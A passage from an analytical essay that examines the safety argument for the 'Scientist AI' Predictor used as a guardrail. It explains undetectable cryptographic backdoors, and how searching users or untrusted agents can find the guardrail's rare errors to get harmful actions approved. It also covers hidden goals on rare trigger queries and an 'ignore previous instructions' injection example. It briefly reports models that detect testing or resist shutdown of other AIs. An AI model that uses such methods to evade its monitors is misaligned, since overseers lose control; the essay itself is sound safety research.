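Bengio and colleagues would generate theories with a GFlowNet or something similar, and these networks can miss good theories without much effect on the training loss. A GFlowNet builds a theory x in steps and should produce it with probability R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the theory's score and Z is the total score of all theories. If there is only one way to build each theory, a standard training loss is

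(log [Z p(x) / R(x)])²

Here p(x) is the probability that the network produces x, and the network also learns Z.

Suppose two theories each have a score of 1, so the network should produce each half the time and learn that Z is 2. Suppose it instead produces the second theory once in a million tries and sets Z to 1. The loss is almost zero on the first theory and about 191 on the second. If the developers train on theories the network itself produces, the average loss is only about 0.0002. But if only the second theory predicts harm from some action, a guardrail that relies on this network will classify the action as safe, and an adversary could find such an action by trial and error.

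Developers usually add some random steps so that the network explores more widely. This helps if the missing theory is easy to reach, but random steps will seldom assemble a theory that takes many particular steps in a row. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives the example of a network that explores this way but may still oversample a region it has already learned and misrepresent other high-probability regions. *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) relates the expected loss to the mismatch between the network's final distribution and the correct one, but the expected loss depends on which examples the developers sample.

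### Backdoors that no practical test can find

In all these experiments, the researchers found the bad inputs. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model can also have bad inputs that nobody can find in practice without a secret key. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a network for approving loans. The company wants to be able to alter a few unimportant details in any application, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the network approves it.

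Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. The first trains the network and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the network's decision reverses. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the network from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing would. An efficient test is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the key. A black-box test uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs, while a white-box test can also use all of its weights.

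The first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart that passes all efficient black-box tests. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that checks whether part of the application is a valid signature for the rest. If it is, the component determines the decision. Otherwise, the original network does.

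Finding an input on which the two networks disagree would therefore require forging a signature. Suppose one in 2^128 random strings, or about one in 3 × 10^38, is a valid signature. If the bank tested a billion random applications per second for a century, its chance of finding a valid signature would be about one in 10^20. The backdoor also has practically no effect on average accuracy. But the company's customers submit only signed applications, which are about 10^38 times more common among their queries than among random ones. None of the average-case bounds limits the error on their applications when the density ratio is that large.

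Neither more sampling nor any efficient search can fix this. Goldwasser and colleagues show that even someone who reads the weights can't find an input that triggers this backdoor, although they may notice that the network contains a component that checks signatures.

A second theorem shows that even that clue can be absent in a simpler kind of network. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer consists of fixed random numbers, and training adjusts only the last layer. The company follows the prescribed training procedure and uses the prescribed data, but draws the "random" numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions, called lattice problems, are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect the pattern, even if the test has access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues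 prove a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer under a different assumption.

These networks are small by current standards, and developers normally train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive such training. Unlike the signature scheme, the second backdoor lets anyone who sees an input before and after the change work out the key by subtraction and use it on other inputs.

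The theorems imply that no efficient test can certify that a network from an untrusted source is robust, because a network that no small change can fool may be indistinguishable from one that the key holder can fool on every input. It may still be possible to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues average a network's answers over copies of the input with slight random noise added, which protects against changes much smaller than the noise.

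Both theorems concern a malicious trainer who plants the backdoor, and how they plant it matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence the network only through the labels on its training examples. For such a backdoor to work, the network must learn from those examples which inputs should trigger it. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard to plant this way.

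Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker could plant the rule and the defender could recover it when the secret was a single position in the input, but neither did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. This matters for hidden goals, which nobody would plant on purpose, so they would have to arise from training. But Kaneko's theorem assumes the defender already has labelled examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and Kaneko points out that an attacker can make those hard to obtain.

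## What the 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI proves, and for which questions

In a 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor's answers will be accurate, and that training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that causes serious harm. Both arguments mix proofs with informal reasoning. They use "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow strictly from their definitions and requirements, and "claim" and "assumption" for the rest.

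### Confident errors

The accuracy argument is about confident falsehoods. At level ρ, the Predictor fails on queries where its answer Q is below ρ/2 but the exact posterior P_n is above ρ, or where Q is above 1 − ρ/2 but P_n is below 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.2, for example, it fails if it answers above 0.9 when the exact posterior is below 0.8. The Predictor has "epistemic caution" if, for every ρ between 0 and 1, the total weight of its failures under the deployment-query distribution λ goes to zero as training continues.

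Every answer that is less than half the exact probability counts as a failure at some ρ, namely any ρ between 2Q and P_n. Smaller underestimates never count. Suppose a guardrail blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm. If the Predictor answers 4% when the exact posterior is 7%, the guardrail approves an action it should block, but this isn't a failure at any ρ. A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also perfectly cautious. So Bengio and colleagues also require an accurate Predictor to approach P_n and to interpret statements as people intended them.

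The proof of caution is short because an assumption does most of the work. Assumption 4.13 supposes that there are error levels δ_t, shrinking to zero as the training step t increases, such that

λ(queries with an error above δ_t) → 0

On any failing query, Q and P_n differ by more than ρ/2. Once δ_t is below ρ/2, every failing query has an error above δ_t, so if the weight of queries with errors above δ_t goes to zero, the weight of failing queries must too (Proposition 4.14). The proposition extends a result about errors in general to confident errors, but it doesn't explain why errors on deployment queries should shrink.

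The system may still give overconfident answers to queries that are rare under λ. In an earlier essay, Bengio listed confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things people can't risk from a superintelligent AI. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) told an audience that, in the limit of unlimited data and computation, they could trust such a system whenever it is confident. Short of that limit, the 2026 paper shows only that confident errors are rare among queries drawn from λ.

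The talk also explains how to get definite answers about uncertain events. Nobody knows yet whether a new drug will harm someone, but the statement "the exact posterior probability of harm is below 5%" is already true or false, given the prior and the data. Developers could also ask the Predictor about this statement, and approve the drug only if it assigns the statement a high probability. This is a useful second check, but the answer still comes from Q. A user who selects queries would need to find one where Q gets both questions wrong, and a network that is wrong about the harm will probably often be wrong about the statement too.

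### A search that keeps up with training

In Assumption 4.13, the query distribution λ can depend on the data but not on the training step t. A selecting user's queries depend on the current Predictor, Q_t, so their distribution, λ_t, changes at each step.

Suppose a chemical supplier uses the Predictor as a guardrail, and customers can put a reference number of any length on their orders. For one order, the exact posterior gives a 60% chance of harm whatever the reference number is. After t rounds of training, the Predictor also outputs 60%, unless the reference number starts with t sevens, in which case it outputs 1%.

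If ordinary customers use random digits, the bad queries have a weight of at most 10^(−t), which goes to zero, so Assumption 4.13 holds. The Predictor also converges on each query, because any reference number starts with finitely many sevens, so the Predictor answers it correctly from some round onwards. Proposition 4.14 applies, so the Predictor is epistemically cautious.

But there is a bad query after every round. A customer who wants the order approved can submit it with the reference numbers 7, 77, 777 and so on until the guardrail lets it through, which takes t attempts after t rounds. After 20 rounds, he needs 20 attempts, while a tester using random reference numbers has at most a one in 10^20 chance of finding a bad query on each try. The bad queries have weight at most 10^(−t) under λ, but always have weight 1 under the customer's λ_t.

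The actual design limits query length, which eventually stops this customer. If reference numbers can have at most 100 digits, the last bad query disappears after round 100. By then, the bad queries' weight has fallen to about 10^(−100), far below what a developer could measure.

A real network is unlikely to have such a neat weakness. But something similar happened in the Go experiments of Tseng and colleagues, where each defence stopped the old adversary and a new search found another position that still worked.

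Assumption 4.13 is strong enough for a user who picks from a fixed number N of random draws, because picking raises the chance of a bad query at most N-fold, and that chance still goes to zero. It isn't strong enough for the customer with the sevens, who uses each refusal to choose his next attempt. One could define λ to include whatever searching users end up asking, but that would assume that they stop finding bad queries, which is what needs to be shown.

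### What makes a Predictor dangerous

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a network at the minimum of the loss can't have hidden goals. The 2026 safety theorem is about networks that haven't reached the minimum. It concerns harms, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, that would take either many errors or very large ones. Designers describe the harmful event, H, in ordinary language.

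Before the Scaffold releases an answer q, the guardrail calculates how much the release would raise the predicted log-odds of H:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, release nothing)

Here logit p is log(p/(1 − p)), c is the context, and negative values of Δ count as zero. If releasing the answer would raise the chance of harm from 1% to 2%, Δ is about 0.70. The Scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at or above a threshold α.

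The definition of a dangerous Predictor covers the whole period of use instead of a single answer:

a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | use Q with its guardrail) − logit P_n(H | never release anything)

Again, negative values count as zero. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds a limit called A_safe. This definition uses the exact posterior, P_n, so a Predictor is dangerous if someone who reasoned perfectly from the available data would expect too much extra harm from using it.

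A guardrail that runs on P_n itself could fail this test. Suppose α is 0.01 and the Scaffold releases a thousand answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.009. If the effects are additive, together they raise the log-odds by 9 and multiply the odds by about 8,000, even though each answer stayed below α. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that a_H(P_n) is at most A_safe, and say developers have to check this for each harm and each way of using the system.

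### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio and colleagues don't allow any training signal that rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The Predictor can learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, but the developers can't reward it for causing good consequences or choose between saved versions of the network on that basis.

They formalize this by relabelling future random events, for example by swapping heads and tails for every coin not yet tossed. The relabelling must leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each Predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way. A process that rewarded a Predictor for causing heads would violate this unless it also rewarded the counterpart equally for causing tails.

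Bengio and colleagues illustrate what invariance rules out with a number that goes up or down by one at each step, where any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling. A Predictor could steer the number to 5 by forecasting a likely rise whenever the number is below 5 and a likely fall whenever it is above. An invariant Predictor can't do that, because if it pushes the number up at 3, it must push it down equally hard at −3, away from 5. They note that it could still steer the number to 0, because swapping up and down leaves 0 where it is.

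The 2026 safety argument includes a proof that the exact posterior is invariant. An imperfect network will almost certainly make some lopsided errors, so the argument requires invariance only of the training process. It places no such condition on users, who may choose queries for their consequences.

The argument also requires the queries that the guardrail uses to assess harm to have a total weight of at least τ_s under the training-query distribution, π. Suppose τ_s is 10% and the Predictor's average error is 10^(−6). The average error on the safety queries is then at most 10^(−5), so at most one in 10,000 of them, by weight, is off by more than 0.1. But if there are 10^12 equally likely safety queries, up to 100 million of them could still be off by that much. This is possible because τ_s is a minimum for their total weight, and each query has a weight of only 10^(−13).

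### The theorem and its proof

If developers repeated the training many times with different random choices, they would get a different Predictor each time. Let ν_t be the distribution of these Predictors at step t, so that ν_0 describes networks that haven't been trained at all. Bengio and colleagues divide the possible values of the loss into narrow bands of equal width, and use two numbers:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band under ν_0.
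- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction within a band.

Theorem 5.26 states that the probability of a dangerous Predictor at any step is at most C_bad × R_shell. The proof adds up the bands:

ν_t(dangerous) = Σ ν_t(dangerous | B) ν_t(B) ≤ Σ C_bad R_shell ν_t(B) = C_bad R_shell

The inequality holds because the dangerous fraction of band B starts at no more than R_shell and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The last step holds because the bands' probabilities sum to one. If one network in a billion is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous networks at most a thousand times more common within a band, the probability that training produces a dangerous network is at most one in a million.

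The mathematics is simple, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, so the theorem is only as informative as the two numbers. They add that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. They expect C_bad to be small because nothing in the training signal points towards the dangerous networks, although training could still favour them by accident.

Bengio described the guarantee to 80,000 Hours as protection against anything that a randomly initialized network couldn't do without incredible luck. The guarantee is weaker than that suggests. A typical random network can't do much, but R_shell compares the Predictor only with random networks that have the same loss. When the Predictor is well trained, those networks are just as accurate and highly capable. They are also too rare to find by sampling, and Bengio and colleagues suggest studying them with methods from statistical physics.

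R_shell also takes the worst band, which can include networks that have learned almost nothing. For example, an untrained network that answers about 50% to everything predicts the same chance of harm whether or not the Scaffold releases an answer, so Δ is close to zero and the guardrail lets everything through. This probably does little harm when the released answers are the network's own, because they contain no information. But if the same network guarded a capable AI agent, it would approve all the agent's proposals, however harmful.

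For that use, R_shell could be close to 1, and the theorem would give no information about the trained network. A more precise version in an appendix to the paper handles each band separately and weights it by how often training is in it. That version would give little weight to the untrained networks by the end of training. The appendix also suggests that starting near 50% is a safe choice. This is true for a guardrail that blocks any high probability of harm, but not necessarily for one that compares two probabilities.

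### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

For an example of a harm that needs many errors, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 initially healthy users. The chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, with the guardrail wrongly approving its reply at 100 critical points in each conversation, or 10,000 points in all. If 1% of the Predictors in a loss band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is

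0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go for a smaller version of this calculation. If only one move in a hundred is good enough, a player who chooses at random has a 10^(−200) chance of making 100 good moves in a row.

The chatbot figure relies heavily on the errors being independent. Bengio and colleagues call it a heuristic, describe the 1% as illustrative, and say their theorem doesn't assume independence. A single misunderstanding could cause thousands of errors. For example, a Predictor that doesn't classify a certain kind of flattery as manipulative will approve it in every conversation. If all 10,000 errors come from five independent misunderstandings that each affect 1% of Predictors, the fraction of Predictors that make all the errors is 10^(−10), compared with 1% if the errors all come from one such misunderstanding.

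KataGo had a weakness like this. It misjudged large rings of stones, so the adversary could beat it repeatedly by building one.

The appendix replaces independence with geometry. Think of the Predictor's errors on d queries as a list of d numbers, which marks a point in d-dimensional space. In the simplest case, all the Predictors in a band lie on a sphere around P_n and are spread evenly over it. Suppose a particular harm depends on m of the queries. On average, these queries account for a share m/d of the total squared error. The fraction of Predictors for which they account for a larger share, v or more, is at most

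exp[−(d/2) D(m/d ‖ v)], where D(a ‖ b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

If 100 of a million queries are critical, the average share is 0.01%. If the harm requires a share of at least 1%, fewer than one Predictor in 10^2,060 is dangerous. If it requires only twice the average share, at most about two in ten million are dangerous. If the average share is enough, roughly half of Predictors are dangerous.

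The paper prints the two arguments of D in the opposite order, which makes the limit too small. For twice the average share, the printed formula gives about 4 in a billion, but the true fraction is about 12 in a billion. With either order, dangerous Predictors become exponentially rarer as d grows if the harm requires an unusually large share of the error.

The full version of the bound has four terms:

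exp[K + K^μ + log N − dΨ]

The last term is the geometric rarity. The others allow for accidental help from training (K), for untrained networks that aren't evenly spread (K^μ), and for the number of error patterns that would cause the harm (N). Bengio and colleagues expect K and log N to grow with the number of critical queries rather than with the much larger d, in which case the last term easily outweighs the others.

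They also note that this fails if Ψ collapses, which can happen when the errors that matter for harm lie along "high-volume flat directions", meaning ways of changing the Predictor that hardly affect the loss. Queries that are rare under π are one source of such directions.

To see how rare these queries must be, suppose the loss is the average squared error and each of the d queries typically contributes an equal share. If the total loss is ε, then π(q) × e(q)² ≈ ε/d for a query q. When π(q) is much smaller than ε/d, the error on that query could be anything up to 1 without exceeding its share. With ε = 10^(−6), this applies to queries that are much less than a millionth as likely as the average query. A real network's answers are linked, so accuracy on common queries probably carries over to many of the rare ones, but the loss itself barely penalizes errors on them.

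### What a searching user does to the bound

Bengio and colleagues don't analyse what happens to R_shell when users search for errors, but their definitions suggest an answer. Whether a Predictor is dangerous depends on a_H(Q), the extra harm expected under P_n from its use, and this depends on what people will ask. If the data include evidence that some users search for errors, P_n reflects this, and a Predictor can become dangerous because of its users even though the network hasn't changed.

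Suppose the chatbot in their example is an untrusted AI system that drafts 1,000 harmful replies at each critical point and sends one that the guardrail approves. As before, 1% of Predictors wrongly approve any given harmful reply, and the errors are independent. The chance that the guardrail rejects all 1,000 drafts is 0.99^1,000, or about 0.00004. The fraction of Predictors that let the chatbot through at all 10,000 points is then

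(1 − 0.99^1,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.65

The search raises the fraction from 10^(−20,000) to about 65%, and to above 99.99% with 2,000 drafts per reply. The Predictors' errors are as scattered as before. The coordination comes entirely from the chatbot, which keeps picking the drafts that work.

The theorem remains true in this case, but it no longer gives any reassurance. C_bad can't be less than 1, because its definition also covers step zero, before training has changed anything. So if 65% of the Predictors in some band are dangerous, the theorem's upper bound on the probability of getting one is at least 65%.

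Bengio and colleagues compare a difficult, harmful outcome to a needle in a haystack. An optimizer can't find such an outcome reliably without some signal that it is getting closer, and their training process withholds that signal from the Predictor. But a user searching for a proposal the guardrail will approve can learn from each answer how close the proposal is to approval, or at least whether it passed. Similarly, KataGo's training didn't reward it for losing large rings of stones, but an adversary optimizing to beat it succeeded by exploiting errors KataGo already made.

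Search is dangerous when an imperfect Predictor's errors are concentrated in a few huge mistakes. If the errors are small and spread over all queries, even a user who checked every query would find nothing serious, and R_shell could stay tiny with only a modest safety margin.

Evidence from real networks, such as those that Gloeckler and colleagues attacked, suggests that networks make large errors on inputs that a search can find. None of these networks was trained the way Bengio and colleagues propose, so the Predictor might do better. But the 2026 paper's requirements don't limit how unevenly the Predictor's errors can be spread.

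### What the proposal leaves out, and how it might resist search

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge these limits, placing adversarial queries, agents built on top of the Predictor, and the effects of finite data and computation outside the paper's scope. LawZero also states that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes. The theorem is about whether training will produce a network that works towards harm by itself, so it would be unfair to fault it for not covering a searching user.

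The omission matters, however, because of how the Scientist AI is meant to be used. In the same statement, LawZero calls it "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". Those systems are often trained to find whatever works, which includes getting a guardrail's approval. When an audience member asked Bengio in 2025 how the guardrail would fit into a larger system, he said developers would need to design the agents so that they don't exploit attacks on the guardrail.

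The first guardrails may not satisfy the theorem's conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the mathematical guarantees require training the network from scratch rather than fine-tuning an existing model. He still thinks fine-tuning is worth doing, and hopes to show by experiment that it makes models more honest.

The Scientist AI's design also includes search. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe a generator that proposes explanations and an estimator that must approve them. They argue that the generator need not be trustworthy as long as the estimator is neutral, and compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited verifier checks the work of a powerful prover.

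In those proof systems, the verifier is very likely to reject a false statement whatever proof the prover offers. This worst-case guarantee is why nobody needs to trust the prover. An estimator that is accurate on average lacks this guarantee, so it may be wrong about the very argument a generator chooses to present.

Some features of the design could make attacks harder, such as the way it labels text. If a web page contains the sentence "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives it as a record that somebody wrote those words, not as an instruction. Likewise, a false claim planted in the training data counts only as evidence that somebody made the claim. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give partial protection, but note that it won't stop attacks on the labelling process. It also wouldn't stop the customer with the sevens, whose order contains no instruction and no false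 claim.

The history of past queries may help more, because the Scaffold can include it in the context, c. If that history showed that a customer had submitted the same refused order 19 times, adding one more seven each time, an exact posterior would raise the probability that the customer was trying to get around the refusal. The real Predictor might do the same. But a longer context also gives it more ways to be wrong, and an attacker with a copy of the network could search in private and submit only the query that works.

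The guardrail could also add up the predicted risk of all the answers it releases and stop when the total reaches a limit, which Bengio and colleagues leave to future work. This would help against many small risks that add up, but not against a user who searches for the guardrail's errors. Refused queries add nothing to the total, and the query that finally passes adds little because its predicted risk is low.

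The Explainer might offer better protection, because the Predictor has to give a probability for each statement in an argument. According to Bengio and colleagues, an argument that is plausible at every step but reaches a false "safe" verdict would therefore raise the loss. Errors should then be harder for an optimizing user to find, since several answers have to fit together. But the loss is an average, so an inconsistency that occurs only in rare arguments raises it very little.

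Bengio's main answer to search is still to train the agent and the guardrail together, but an appendix to the 2026 paper limits how developers could do this. If they trained the Predictor on feedback about the effects of its own actions, they would reintroduce pressure towards consequences, which the design excludes, and the theorem would no longer apply. The agent would therefore have to learn from a fixed record of experience or from the Predictor's own forecasts.

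Another appendix offers a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the Predictor approaches P_n, and a guardrail running on P_n would be safe, then the real guardrail becomes safe in the limit of unlimited training. Because there are finitely many possible queries, this safety eventually extends to users who search through them, but the result does not show how much training that takes.

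Bengio and colleagues also propose a way to test the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare. Researchers would train many networks independently, group them by loss, and look for dangerous ones within each group. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, since the search might have missed them. The test would be relevant to a guardrail only if researchers also searched for queries that each network gets wrong, because a network can look harmless on ordinary queries and still approve a harmful proposal that someone has selected.

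## Whether a goal could hide in questions the average barely counts

A network can give harmful answers without having a hidden goal, meaning a disposition to err in ways that bring about some particular outcome. LawZero claims that its Predictor pursues no goals of its own. The argument that Bengio and colleagues made for this in 2025 comes down to four premises:

1. The prior and the data determine one correct answer to every query.
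2. Training brings the Predictor's answers close to the correct ones.
3. A hidden goal would make some answers wrong.
4. Answers this close to correct leave no room for the errors that a goal would need.

The last premise is the weakest, but the others need qualifications too.

### One correct answer, and a network near it

A critic of the 2025 plan argued in an online discussion that a unique solution still leaves the system some freedom. Several world models may fit the data, each with its own consistent set of answers, and a superintelligent system could pick among them without anyone noticing.

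The exact posterior leaves no such freedom, because it averages over world models. If a model with 70% of the weight gives an event a probability of 0.9 and a model with the other 30% gives it 0.1, the only correct answer is 0.66. But the objection applies to an imperfect network. If training finds only the first model, the network will output 0.9 and give matching answers to every related question, so checking its answers against each other won't reveal the mistake.

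Uniqueness also doesn't depend on who chose the prior and the data. Bengio and colleagues (2026) mention that somebody could engineer either one so that the exact posterior steers people towards harm, but they leave this possibility out of scope. If somebody did this, a network could serve that person's goal with zero loss.

The second premise is true if "close" means close on average. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with training by reward, where more computing power may uncover a way of cheating that scores better than the intended behaviour. In their approach, no set of answers scores better than P_n, so extra computation can't uncover such a cheat. This is an advantage, but it does little for queries that rarely come up in training.

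### Would a goal show up as an error?

Suppose a network contained a process with its own aims but returned exactly P_n on every query. Its users would get the same answers as from a network without such a process, so the consequences would be the same. Bengio and colleagues also judge intention by behaviour, looking for a system that reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

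The 2026 design handles self-fulfilling election forecasts, which seem to be an exception, by using a separate query for each forecast that could be published, such as "What is her chance of winning if we publish 60%?" Each query has one correct answer, so a network that favoured a candidate would have to get at least one wrong.

The third premise therefore holds up well if a goal matters only through the answers people receive. But the errors could still be small or rare, and the average loss does not distinguish small errors from rare ones.

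### A billionth of the weight

Suppose the loss on each query is the KL divergence between the exact answer and the Predictor's, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The loss is 10 nats if the Predictor gives a probability of e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, to something that has probability 1 under P_n. The 2026 design stores answers with a fixed number of binary digits and keeps them strictly between 0 and 1. With 14 digits, the smallest possible answer is 1/16,384, so the loss on any answer is at most about 9.7 nats.

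Now take a Predictor that is exact except on a set of trigger queries with a total weight of 10^(−9). If each trigger costs at most 10 nats, the triggers add at most this much to the average loss:

10^(−9) × 10 = 10^(−8)

With 10^12 equally likely queries, 1,000 of them would be triggers. The Predictor could be confidently wrong about all of them, and this would add only 10^(−8) nats to the average loss. Even if developers had reduced the average loss to 10^(−6) nats, which would be an extremely good result, these triggers could account for at most 1% of it.

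The same loss could come from tiny errors everywhere. Moving an answer of 0.5 by a small amount δ adds about 2δ² nats of loss, so the Predictor could shift every such answer by about 0.007 percentage points with a loss of 10^(−8). A developer who knows only the average loss can't tell this network from the one with 1,000 terrible answers.

The bound limits the combined weight of large errors, but not which questions they fall on or whether they serve a goal. The 1,000 wrong answers might be unrelated mistakes about beetles, or they might all be assurances that it is safe to copy the Predictor's weights to an outside server.

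Rarity limits what a hidden goal could achieve, though, because the Predictor could act on it only when someone asked a trigger question. If a company asked a million questions a day and they resembled draws from π, a trigger would come up about once every 1,000 days. At that rate, a harm that required 100 wrong approvals would take more than 270 years. The triggers would be dangerous only if they were much more common in use than in training, or if one wrong answer could do the damage. The network would also need some way to recognize them.

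Developers may generate most training queries artificially, while real requests come with typing errors, long histories and small details that fit together. If the network's answers depended on that difference, most real queries could be triggers. Bengio and colleagues cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which language models could tell when researchers were testing them, and sometimes behaved differently. Developers had trained those models differently from the Predictor, so the research shows that networks can learn this kind of dependence, but not that the Predictor would.

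### Why a coordinated pattern should be rare

Bengio and colleagues reasonably reply that a pattern of errors isn't likely just because the average bound allows it. Nothing in their training process rewards such a pattern, and their safety theorem shows that dangerous networks are unlikely if they start out rare and training doesn't favour them by accident. In his 2025 talk, Bengio argued that agentic predictors fill an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors.

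The trigger example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose each of the 1,000 wrong answers is equally likely to help or hinder a given outcome, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 help it is 2^(−1,000), or about 10^(−301).

Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that an AI would have to deviate quite a bit from the Bayesian answers to achieve something bad, and that the training objective penalizes those deviations. It does, but the size of the penalty depends on how much weight the queries carry in the average. Correcting all 1,000 triggers would reduce the average loss by at most 10^(−8), while correcting a minor weakness on common queries could easily reduce it a thousand times as much.

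The 2026 paper also considers an inner optimizer, a process inside the network that searches for ways to achieve an objective nobody specified. According to Bengio and colleagues, a dangerous inner optimizer would have to show up in the Explainer's written arguments or keep causing wrong answers to safety queries. They admit that a network may have internal beliefs it can't express in words, which would never appear in an explanation. For that case, they rely on the coordinated errors being rare.

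The Predictor's lack of memory should make coordination even harder, since each answer would have to fit a plan without any stored record of earlier ones. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a hidden agent might work out its situation from clues in the query, and suggested leaving out any reference to the AI. The 2026 guardrail can't follow this advice because its queries are about what will happen if the system releases a particular answer. They may also include a history of past queries. The safety queries therefore contain much of the information a coordinated plan would need.

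### How errors could line up without a reward

The figure of 10^(−301), like the earlier one for the mental-health chatbot, is calculated as if the errors were independent, but a single mistake could cause all 1,000. For the errors to serve a goal, that mistake would have to push them all towards the same outcome.

The Predictor's ordinary work could be one source of a hidden goal. To explain what people write, it has to model liars, salespeople and AI agents, including what each would say to get its way. The 2026 design separates modeling what they say from judging whether it is true by using different forms for "the agent wrote that copying the files is safe" and "copying the files is safe".

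Bengio and colleagues discuss the risk that the factual form might not generalize to subjects where the training data rarely use it. To address this, they propose making the Predictor estimate whether a claim is true every time it explains why someone made that claim. They also propose testing the Predictor on pairs of queries that differ only in form, and checking whether its answers stay the same when queries are paraphrased or translated.

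Suppose the separation nevertheless fails on one rare kind of query, such as those with very long logs written by an AI agent. When the network is asked whether an action is safe, it returns the probability that the agent would call it safe. If the agent seeks approval, every error favours the agent. Nobody rewarded this outcome. The errors are all in the same direction because they come from the same failure to generalize.

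Whether training would correct this failure depends on how often training draws the affected queries. If they have a total weight of 10^(−9), then 10^12 draws will include about 1,000 of them, many with a very large loss. One rule causes all the errors, so a few corrections might fix most of them. If the total weight is 10^(−15), there is a 99.9% chance that the same number of draws will include none of them.

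A network may first learn a general habit, which training then corrects on common queries but not on very rare ones. The network would not have to learn a rule that applies only to rare queries, which may seem too contrived. This seems most plausible for the stopgap guardrails based on existing language models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such models acquire implicit goals by imitating people, and gave the example of models that disobey instructions to protect other AIs from being shut down. Fine-tuning might remove a habit like this from ordinary conversations but not from unusual ones. The 2026 argument assumes that developers train the Predictor from scratch, which rules out this particular source.

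Bengio and colleagues suggest a way to test whether training favours dangerous networks even when no reward encourages danger. Researchers would choose a measurable property as a proxy for danger and compare networks with nearly equal losses. They would then check whether anything that influences training, such as the gradients or the curvature of the loss, predicts which networks have that property. If it does, training could be favouring the dangerous ones.

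### Telling an aim from an accident

Suppose a guardrail screens proposals from two mining companies, A and B, and P_n would block every proposal in a certain group. One Predictor has scattered errors and wrongly approves 1% of each company's proposals in that group. Another wrongly approves 2% of A's and none of B's. If both companies submit the same number of these proposals, each Predictor wrongly approves 1% overall.

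| Who submits the proposals | Predictor with scattered errors | Predictor whose errors favour A |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies, 1,000 random proposals each | About 10 wrong approvals for each company | About 20 wrong approvals, all for A |
| Someone searching on A's behalf | One wrong approval per 100 attempts | One wrong approval per 50 attempts |
| Someone searching on B's behalf | One wrong approval per 100 attempts | None |

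**Scattered error.** When nobody chooses proposals for their scores, the first Predictor makes mistakes at its average rate and favours neither company. Developers can test for this by submitting random proposals and counting how many wrong approvals help each company. If there were 20 wrong approvals and each was equally likely to help either company, all 20 would help A only about once in a million tests. The developers can also retrain the network from a different random start, which should move scattered errors to other proposals.

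Now suppose the errors are scattered, and a planner working for A exploits them by submitting proposals every week until one passes. All the wrong approvals benefit A, and over time the planner and the guardrail bring about the outcome that the guardrail was supposed to prevent. Together they behave like a misaligned agent and meet the behavioural standard for intention in the 2026 paper. The Predictor itself has no goal, but Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be agentic even if its Predictor is not.

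We can test where the aim lies by having the planner search on B's behalf instead of A's. If the harmful approvals then start to benefit B, the aim lies outside the Predictor. Observing the planner only when it searches on A's behalf would not show where the aim lies, because both Predictors in the table return the results it searches for.

If the Predictor's errors serve an aim of its own, the harm keeps the same direction whoever is searching, and even when nobody is. This pattern doesn't prove that the Predictor has an aim, because the network may simply be bad at judging the kind of mine that A operates. Developers can test for an aim by changing what the answers bring about, for example by stating in the query's context that each approved site will go to the other company. A Predictor that was merely bad at judging A's mines would keep approving A's proposals, while one whose errors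 served A would start approving B's instead.

A defender of the 2025 plan made a similar distinction in the online discussion. A dangerous agent's outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, so they have to change if people respond to them differently. The answers of an ideal oracle (a system that only answers questions) depend on a standard such as truth and stay the same however people respond.

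These tests also classify the Predictor that repeats what an agent would say. It would favour A or B depending on whose agent wrote the log, so the aim belongs to that agent. But all the tests need queries on which the errors occur. If a Predictor favours A only on triggers with a weight of 10^(−9), a few thousand random proposals will almost certainly miss them, and the backdoor theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that even a directed search can fail.

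### When the world model doesn't match the world

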